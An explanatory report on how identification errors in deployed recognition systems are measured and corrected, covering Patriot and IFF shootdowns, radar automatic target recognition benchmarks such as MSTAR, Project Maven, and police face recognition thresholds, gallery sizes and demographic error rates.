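# Target identification errors in deployed recognition systems: how they are measured, hidden and corrected

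## How recognition systems identify targets and faces, and what counts as an error

A recognition system takes a reading from a sensor, such as a radar or a camera, and labels the object or person detected. Air defence batteries use such systems to tell enemy missiles from friendly aircraft, armies use them to find vehicles in radar images of the ground, and police forces use them to match a face on video with a photograph on file. The label usually goes to a person, who decides whether to fire, look again or make an arrest. Some weapons can fire based on the label unless someone stops them.

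US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and police in the United States have arrested innocent people after a face search pointed to them. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* covers another mistaken shootdown, in 2026, in which nobody died.

It is harder to find out how often such systems go wrong. Trials take place under selected conditions, militaries keep many results secret, and the same police record can look excellent or poor depending on how the force counts errors. Outsiders have to rely on public information, and they first need to know how a system arrives at a label.

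### Challenge and reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses coded radio signals to identify friendly aircraft. For example, a missile battery transmits a coded signal to an approaching aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder (a radio that answers automatically) sends back a code. If the code is correct, the crew's display shows a friend and the crew holds fire. Civil air traffic control uses an offshoot of the same technology. *Identification Friend or Foe* (European Security & Defence, 2022) explains that a ground radar sends its request on 1,030 megahertz and the airliner answers on 1,090 megahertz with its identity and altitude.

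This method produces only a reply or no reply, with no score or threshold. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft will also seem silent if its transponder is broken or the battery has not loaded the aircraft's codes. Mode 5, a newer US version, therefore adds a last challenge just before weapons release, which should draw a reply even from a transponder on standby, according to *Mark XIIA IFF* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

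### Behaviour and signature

Enemy missiles do not reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges, so an air defence system has to infer what they are from how they fly. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, starts with a track, the radar's record of a moving object it is following. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer compares the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with criteria that programmers have set. It then gives the track a classification, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on radars). The system also sorts targets into unknown, friendly and hostile, and the crew may engage a hostile one, according to the U.S. Army field manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*.

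Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode, so the mode matters when someone claims that a human was in control.

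Patriot's criteria work like the threshold in other systems. Broader criteria catch more real missiles but also match more aircraft that fly like missiles. The radar can also make an error called a false track, in which it follows something that is not there. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3* lists reducing false tracks among the aims of an upgrade.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and labels objects in sensor data without the objects' cooperation. Much of it works on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can picture the ground in nearly any weather and light. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, in 1993. That design discards empty background, separates likely targets from clutter, and then identifies each target.

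Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, described a later Lincoln Laboratory system in enough detail to follow a single tank through it:

1. A detector flags the tank because it stands out in radar contrast, and the software cuts a small picture around it.
2. Another module measures features such as length and width. The software combines these and other clues into a score for target likeness.
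3. The software ranks the candidates by score and applies a threshold.
4. The classifier compares each remaining picture with stored templates, 72 for each vehicle type, or one for every five degrees of viewing angle. It converts the closest fit for each type into a confidence value.
5. An image analyst sees the label, the confidence value and the best-fitting templates, and settles what goes into the report to the commander.

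The analyst at the end of this chain can overrule a wrong label but will probably never notice a tank that the detector missed at the beginning. This kind of human review is therefore much better at removing false alarms than at recovering missed targets, and the same is true in face recognition. Newer ATR software mostly learns its features from data rather than using hand-built ones, but Zhou and colleagues still divide the task into detection and classification.

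### Comparing faces

Face recognition compares a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person, with a gallery of stored images. For example, police might submit a frame from a shop camera that recorded a burglar. The algorithm compares the frame with each image in the gallery, often photographs that police took of people on arrest, and gives each pair a score for how similar it finds them. This score is not the probability that the two images show the same person, and its scale differs from product to product. In slides by Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best candidate in an example search scores 3.142. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British trial, uses thresholds in the thousands.

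An operator can usually set how many candidates a search returns and the minimum score they need. In Grother's example, a search with no threshold returns eight candidates, and a reviewer may look at all of them. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top candidate, because the second scored 2.998. A search with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the person being searched for has never been in the gallery, so most names on such a list must be wrong. The list is a set of leads and does harm only if someone treats it as an identification.

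British police call this kind of search, run after the event, retrospective face recognition. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, then an investigating officer reviews the match alongside the other evidence, according to the UK Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, a gallery of wanted people. A score above the threshold raises an alert, and an officer on the spot decides what to do. Some forces also let officers photograph a person they have stopped and run a search from a phone.

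### Counting errors

A false positive is a wrong match or a wrong hostile label, and a false negative is a true target or true match that the system misses. Identifying either error requires ground truth, which is what the object or person really was, established independently of the system. Novak and colleagues knew it in advance because their test images showed eighteen military vehicles of known type at an arsenal in Alabama. Police on a street have to establish it afterwards by finding out who they stopped.

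The invented counts below describe one day of live face recognition in a city centre.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No alert | 10 | 99,930 | 99,940 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The system made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Whether that is good depends on the denominator, the total the errors are divided by. The false positives are 0.02 per cent of all faces scanned but a third of alerts, so an officer who acts on an alert will stop the wrong person one time in three. Both figures are correct, and a police force and its critics can each quote one honestly. Neither figure includes the 10 false negatives, which mean the system missed a fifth of the 50 wanted people.

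The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match or raises an alert. Raising it means fewer innocent people are stopped but more wanted people are missed. When the two groups' scores overlap, no change to the threshold can reduce both errors at once.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at. If only 5 wanted people walk past instead of 50, the same software at the same threshold finds 4 of them and still raises about 20 false alerts, so five alerts in six are wrong. In an extreme case, British Transport Police's live cameras at London stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group calls the trial a failure,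 although the error rate per face was tiny. Real targets can be similarly rare in air defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

Larger galleries similarly produce more false positives. If the similarity score for photographs of two different people exceeds the threshold with probability *f*, and the gallery holds *N* images, then a search for someone who is not in it gives about *N* × *f* false positives. NIST gives this formula for the case where *f* is roughly the same for everyone. If *f* is one in ten million and the gallery holds a million images, roughly one such search in ten returns a false match.

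### Software error and system error

A software error is an output (a label, a match or an alert) that disagrees with ground truth, even if the software has no bug. In 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado after its computer wrongly labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. The computer was working as designed, because the Tornado met the programmed criteria for that label.

A system error is a wrong action, or a wrong failure to act, by the software, people, procedures and communications as a whole. Software errors and system errors can occur separately. If a live camera raises a false alert and the officer checks the person's identity and apologises, the software error has inconvenienced the person but has not led to a wrongful arrest. A system error without a software error occurs when a face search returns a ranked list of lookalikes, as the operator set it up to do,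 and a detective wrongly arrests the person at the top without further enquiry.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado case named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, missing communications equipment and a fault in the aircraft's IFF. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame.

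The distinction between software error and system error affects how to read almost any published accuracy figure. The National Physical Laboratory measured only what the algorithm returned, not the judgement of human operators, so its figures are rates of software error. A rate of system error would need different data, such as the share of arrests following a face search that were wrongful, and those data are much harder to obtain.

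### What the public records can show

Accident inquiries give the most detailed account of an error. The Royal Air Force board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, and could determine which failures combined. But an inquiry covers one event, so it cannot give an error rate, and the public often sees only part of it. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* explains that the British Parliament receives a summary in non-technical language, and the Defense Science Board's full report is secret. Inquiries into the same event can also differ in emphasis. The US account in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, which was one of eight factors the British board identified.

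Unlike inquiries, trial reports have a known ground truth and a full count of identification attempts. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, and the algorithm ranked the right person first every time. The photographs were generally good, though, whereas police in the field also submit blurred ones. Military trial reports also have gaps. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* mentions deficiencies with Patriot and with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, but leaves the details to a classified assessment.

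Police statistics cover real use. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 34,400 faces and 11 alerts in the city centre on 29 December 2025. Police confirmed ten of the alerts as true and recorded the eleventh as true but unconfirmed. The register doesn't count wanted people who walked past without an alert, and it could hardly do so, since nobody knows who they were. Such figures can therefore be used to calculate a false positive rate, if the police's own checks are sound, but not a false negative rate.

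Audits look at practice, including cases that never became scandals. Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Inspectors can show that a safeguard is weak but not necessarily how many people have been harmed as a result, because an unchallenged wrong identification looks much like a right one in a case file.

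Lawsuits reveal details that police forces would not volunteer, but a complaint is one side's account. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports an allegation that North Dakota police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence. Suits also come only from people who learned that a face search was involved and found a lawyer. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That figure is a minimum, and there is no total to compare it with.

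### The order of work

Each kind of record covers a different stage in a system's life, so the practical order for an assessor is to follow those stages. Trials before use come first, for target recognition software and then for face recognition, where the assessor also needs to examine the choice of threshold. These trials give the error rates operators had reason to expect. Counts from actual use come next and show whether those expectations held.

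Error counts don't explain why errors happened, so individual cases then need to be reconstructed. Shootdowns, IFF failures and wrongful arrests leave different evidence, so the report treats them separately. It then examines whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes, and after that the errors that no record contains. Correction comes later because confirming that a fix worked requires comparable counts from before and after it. The question of how well these methods carry over to other AI systems now in use has to wait until they have been tried on radars and cameras.

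## Testing target recognition software before it is fielded

Testers run automatic target recognition (ATR) software on images of objects they have already identified and count its mistakes. The error rate is a fair guide to performance in the field only if conditions there resemble those of the test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in the landscapes it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new ones. Buyers therefore need to know the test conditions as well as the error rate.

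### Targets, confusers and the confusion matrix

Testers start with a target set, the list of objects that the software must recognise, and collect images of each. They add confusers, which are objects that resemble targets but are not on the list, such as tractors or an ally's vehicles. They also need images of empty ground, because that is most of what the software scans when it searches a wide area.

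The results go into a confusion matrix, a table of what each object was against what the software called it. These counts are invented:

| Object | Called tank | Called troop carrier | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 troop carriers | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| 100 tractors (confusers) | 30 | 5 | 65 |

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the software reports under any name, here 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. Identification probability is the share that it names correctly, here 155 out of 200, or 78 per cent, but some testers divide by the 180 detected targets and get 86 per cent. Precision is the share of reports that are right. Of the 125 "tank" reports, 80 are correct, or 64 per cent. If the testers had left out the tractors, precision would have been 84 per cent with the same software.

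The false alarm rate is usually the number of wrong reports per square kilometre searched. If the software reports 100 targets in 50 square kilometres of empty ground, the rate is two per square kilometre.

The U.S. Army's *AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar*, a request for information from vendors, asks for detection probability, identification probability and false alarm rate on "relevant datasets", along with the training data requirements. All three figures depend on the threshold setting and on which datasets the vendor considers relevant. A vendor who quotes the detection probability from one setting and the false alarm rate from another is reporting a combination that the software does not achieve at any single setting.

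Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is easy to misread. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a terrorism predictor that is 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless, because it always answers that no attack is coming.

A correct answer also means only that the object belongs to a class in the target set. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by finding objects in drone video, was in use during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor says they were labourers driving home from work, and the US military rejected his claim. A trial that scores vehicle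 detection would count this detection as a success whether or not the men were labourers.

### MSTAR and its 99 per cent

The best-known public test set for radar ATR is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, released in the late 1990s. An airborne radar recorded military vehicles from almost every compass direction. Researchers mostly use ten vehicle types. They train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (how far below the horizontal the radar points) and test on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

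Recent networks score about 99 per cent under the standard operating condition. Extended operating conditions deliberately make the test images differ from the training images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes several. In two of them, software trained at 17 degrees is tested on three vehicle types at angles up to 45 degrees, or on four types at 30 degrees. Another uses different versions of the BMP2 and T72 armoured vehicles, which can differ in details such as side skirts, and another adds noise to the images.

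The standard condition is easy because the training and test images differ by only two degrees in depression angle. It is also flawed because a network can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and left only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

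Because of how the images were collected, all the pictures of one vehicle type often share the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the brightness of the target relative to the ground follows similar patterns in the training and test images. A network that relies on the ground therefore loses little accuracy under the standard condition.

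Shaya's result proves that a network can score well from the background alone, but it doesn't prove that a network uses the background when the vehicle is also visible. The vehicle with a little ground around it was also enough for a good score, at 98.5 per cent. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, is better evidence that a network relies on the background. They removed the background from the images shown to a classifier trained on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Some of that fall may have occurred because images with no background were unfamiliar to the classifier, but so large a drop is hard to reconcile with a classifier that relies mostly on the vehicle.

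Researchers have known about the problem since 2004, but papers still report the 99 per cent figure. MSTAR's test images are also public. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) points out that developers know all of them in advance and can tune their methods to them. It recommends a fixed test set with secret labels.

### When the field differs from the trial

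A radar image of a vehicle shows a pattern of bright reflections, many from corners and flat surfaces. According to Zhou and colleagues, small changes in viewing angle can change which reflections dominate, and the image also depends on the vehicle's configuration and materials, camouflage, and the sensor's resolution. Turning a turret or fitting side skirts therefore changes the data the software gets, even though a person would still see the same tank.

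Shaya measured how much accuracy falls when the depression angle changes, using ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Every network trained on the same number of images and was then tested at angles missing from its training data. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Accuracy at the training angles was mostly above 70 per cent, and between 83 and 89 per cent for networks that trained on a single angle.

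Covering more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. Training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, while splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 per cent. A vendor with far more data might get a different result, but Shaya did not test this. Still, a vendor's claim that its training data covers many angles is of little use unless the vendor also gives the number of images at each.

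Terrain had a larger effect. For the test that produced the 22.8 per cent, Shaya trained on images from a sandstone site and bare soil and tested on images from a factory, an urban area and woodland. Cutting away most of the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The rest of the loss may come from the ground still visible around each vehicle, from the small and uneven training set, or from real differences in how a vehicle appears on radar in cluttered surroundings.

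SARATR-X, a larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, scoring 16.8 per cent on the new scenes. It also relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. The two models rank in the opposite order in the benchmark's official results, so it is uncertain which is better, but neither comes close to solving the problem.

Gaps in the target library cause a different failure. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and the other ten had images only at an angle 45 degrees away. The software identified those ten correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. The network had apparently learned to label any vehicle shown from the test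 angle as one of those 30.

The problem is worse when the training data contain no examples of a confuser. Software that must choose from a list will label the confuser as something on that list, and a trial without confusers cannot measure how often this happens.

### An average that hides a failure

Suppose a buyer requires 85 per cent accuracy and a vendor tests on 1,000 images, 900 of them from terrain like that in the training data. The image counts are invented, but the accuracy in each row comes from Shaya.

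| Terrain | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 871 | 96.8% |
| New | 100 | 23 | 22.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 894 | 89.4% |

The software passes its test, and the army then sends it to a place where 700 of every 1,000 images show new terrain. It gets about 290 of the 300 images of familiar terrain right and 160 of the 700 images of new terrain, so its accuracy drops to 45 per cent even though the software has not changed.

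The vendor can also raise the score without improving the software, by testing it on more familiar images. With 980 familiar images and 20 new ones, overall accuracy would be 95 per cent. The only protection is to report a separate result for each condition, based on enough images to be reliable. If software makes no errors in 30 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests). Thirty images of one parked truck from neighbouring angles are not independent, so they justify even less confidence.

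### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

In an experiment made public in December 2021, the US Air Force tested target recognition software under conditions that differed from those in its training data. The software had trained on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

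The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson's account does not include the number of images or how the testers calculated the 90 per cent. It is an anecdote from a senior official rather than a trial report. The gap between confidence and accuracy still matters, because analysts may use confidence to decide which labels to check. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence labels would have missed most of these errors.

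More figures are available for Project Maven, mostly from journalists. In the best-known result, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell to 30 per cent in snow. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, attributes these numbers to Bloomberg. York gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of Maven's drop comes from snow making tanks harder for anyone to see. The comparison also omits false alarms.

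A week after combat trials began, Maven's accuracy was about 80 per cent, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, writes that more than half of its detections in the early Somalia deployment were wrong. The two figures come from different theatres, but they could both be right even for a single deployment. Software can correctly label 80 per cent of the people and vehicles in a video and still produce more false reports than true ones if it also mistakes many rocks and trees for them.

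Manson's book (2026) has the most useful evidence on how models perform when conditions change. According to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Background and target variant also affect results in the radar benchmarks, but these failures occurred with other sensors and in real use.

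The same review reports ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections for analysts to discard. On the busiest day that Kraus mentions, American staff passed 267 locations to the Ukrainians.

These figures are old, and Maven's current software may be much better. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the team gathering more satellite images in 2022 and asking contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight. Manson also says that target recognition on board autonomous drones has not been successful. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but fitting the algorithms to many kinds of drone proved difficult.

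Officials have since said more about scale and speed. Over 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. By November 2025, computer vision models at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*. Neither figure measures how often detections are correct.

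An Air Force exercise in June 2025 compared Maven with people. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes four days in a simulated battle space. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, teams compared the software's recommendations with courses of action that operators had devised themselves. This tested the software's advice about what to do with a target, not its ability to identify one.

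Outsiders have few ways to find the missing information. Kraus notes that Maven is exempt from freedom of information requests, and Shabibi reports that the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria is classified. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) publishes reviews of many weapons, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not include Maven in its lists of joint and Army programmes.

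Publishing a trial's design does not guarantee a usable error rate, as a civilian trial in Ukraine shows. In August and September 2025, the charity Norwegian People's Aid gave one survey team software that finds mines and other explosives in drone images, while another team worked without it. Htut reports in *AI and Non-Technical Survey* that accuracy was up to 2.85 times greater with the software. But "accuracy" means the share of assigned land that a team confirmed as hazardous, and the teams surveyed different villages. A team would score higher if its villages were more heavily mined or if it marked too much land, regardless of the software. Htut acknowledges that the study does not establish cause. Users can mark each detection as confirmed, suspect or removed, and the share removed would be a much more direct measure of false alarms.

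### What a buyer should require

As of February 2025 there were no published procedures for validating machine learning models used by the US armed services, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. A buyer therefore has to write the requirements into the contract:

1. The vendor reports the full confusion matrix for each combination of terrain, weather, angle, sensor and target variant that the buyer expects, with the number of images in each. The minimum score applies to the worst combination that matters, not to the average.

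2. The trial includes confusers and empty ground, and every figure comes from the threshold that operators will use. If someone changes the threshold later, the old results no longer apply.

3. The buyer, or an independent laboratory, holds test images that the vendor has never seen. They should come from different places, days and individual vehicles. A random split is too easy, since Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The standard ATRNet-STAR test uses such a split, so its scores of over 90 per cent are probably generous.

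4. The vendor repeats the trial with the vehicle removed and again with the background removed. Shaya estimates the cost at two extra training runs per setting. A high score without the vehicle is a reason to demand tests in new terrain before going further.

5. The software can answer "unknown". Because an operator normally knows the radar's angle, Shaya proposes a simple rule that sends an image to an analyst when the nearest library image of a candidate vehicle is too far from that angle.

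6. The vendor checks confidence against accuracy in each condition. Among labels with 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten should be right, in snow as well as in summer.

7. Any comparison with human analysts uses the same images for both, including the difficult ones, and counts false alarms as well as hits.

8. The testers look for failures on purpose. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) recommends moving from static scores to stress tests that search for the conditions in which a system breaks. Simulation can suggest where to look, but only real images can confirm that the simulation is right. SAMPLE, a public set that pairs real and simulated radar images, covers depression angles of only 14 to 17 degrees, so agreement there would not justify trusting simulated images at 45.

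9. The vendor repeats the trial after every retraining and before use in a new region. The software also needs to record its inputs and outputs, because the guidebook's method for spotting a change in conditions is to compare recent inputs with the data from training and testing.

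## Testing face recognition and choosing its threshold

A face search has no fixed list of classes to choose from, and often the correct answer is that the person is not in the gallery. Testers therefore run both mated searches, in which the person in the probe also has a photograph in the gallery, and non-mated searches, in which the person does not, so any match is wrong.

### Two error rates and one threshold

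The false negative identification rate is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of non-mated searches that return anybody at or above the threshold. A non-mated search counts once whether it returns one wrong person or ten. Some reports give the hit rate, which is the share of mated searches that succeed, instead of the false negative identification rate.

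The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports these rates for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software that British police were using to search the Police National Database (PND). Testers ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 images. The second and third columns below show the results, and the last two apply them to an invented batch of 1,000 searches, 400 for people in the gallery and 600 for people who are not.

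| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate | People missed, of 400 | False matches, of 600 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 32 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 1 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds six more people and adds 15 false matches. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds two more people and adds 63 false matches. A murder squad with time to check every lead might accept those extra false matches, but a force looking for shoplifters probably should not. Grother therefore describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. But owners often use the threshold the developer recommends, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and the developer may have chosen it using a different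 population.

The base rate also matters, because a police force that mostly searches for people with no arrest photograph would get more false matches at every threshold.

A threshold that suits one product is meaningless for another, and often for the next version of the same product. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 Paravision algorithm scored the pair 0.41, which fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 NEC algorithm scored the same pair higher, at 0.56, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high with that algorithm, and Grother lists the result as a failed match.

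### The size of the gallery

Police can search about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody on the Police National Database (PND), according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons, a search for someone who is not in the database would make 19 million comparisons and return about 19 wrong images.

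NIST's tests of one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller against a passport, use a false match rate of one in a million as a default setting. At that setting, Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked just above the middle of more than 350, failed to match 1.08 per cent of genuine pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A false match rate of one in a million works well for a single comparison but is far too high for 19 million, which would produce about 19 false matches on average.

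The product of gallery size (*N*) and false match rate (*f*) stops working as a probability once it is near or above one. NIST's full formula for the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. For 19 million images it gives these results:

| False match rate per comparison | Expected wrong images per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 19 | almost certain |
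| 1 in 10 million | 1.9 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.19 | 17% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.019 | 1.9% |

To limit false matches to one in every hundred searches for people not in the database (non-mated searches), the software would need a false match rate of about one in two billion. If half of the 25,000 monthly PND searches were non-mated, even a rate of one in a billion would produce a false match in roughly 240 searches a month.

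The real numbers are uncertain for two reasons. The database holds 19 million images but fewer people, because police photograph some people many times, so 19 wrong images might show only a dozen lookalikes. The formula also assumes that the software makes *N* separate comparisons. Some algorithms instead adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, or use an index to avoid comparing everything, and NIST has found that some of these keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. A test on one small gallery can't show which way a product behaves, so an assessor needs to test it at two gallery sizes.

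Small watchlists have a similar problem when the crowd is large. NIST gives the example of a casino that watches for 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of setting off a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce five.

### NIST's continuing tests

NIST runs the best-known public comparison of face recognition algorithms, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers may submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST (2016), and NIST tests it on its own collections of mugshots, visa photographs and border images. Some tests use profile views, or pairs of photographs taken more than ten years apart.

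NIST ranks search algorithms in two ways. For investigations, it applies no threshold and checks whether the right person appears among the candidates. For automated uses, such as boarding an aircraft, it sets a threshold that keeps false positives rare and then counts the misses. The same algorithm has a lower miss rate without a threshold, so a buyer can't interpret a vendor's figure without knowing which test it came from.

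The best algorithms do very well on both. In February 2023 Idemia's algorithm matched 99.88 per cent of faces correctly in the test on 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In 2024 an NEC algorithm missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found when its threshold was set to allow one false positive in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

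NIST then suspended its tests until September 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Results from before and after the break may therefore not be comparable. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every mugshot search test in the newest results, from August 2026, including one with 12 million identities. It also reported over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 algorithm when matching visa photographs to border images. The vendor chose which results to highlight, and its rank does not show how often the software is wrong.

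NIST measures differences between demographic groups in a separate part of the evaluation. The gallery holds 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 adults, and the probes are 858,098 high-quality photographs from application offices. NIST has no reliable record of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents. It sorts people by sex and by four regions: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe.

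False positive rates differ between these groups far more than miss rates do. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women have more chances of a false match. Correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 60.

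In an extreme example from one-to-one tests, one algorithm using a single threshold wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. NIST attributes such gaps to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who did not train for equal false positive rates. The gaps appear even with good photographs.

False matches are roughly 10 to 100 times rarer between people of different sexes or regional origins than between people who share both. The wrong person in a search result therefore usually has the same sex and regional origin as the person police are looking for, which probably makes the mistake harder for a human to spot.

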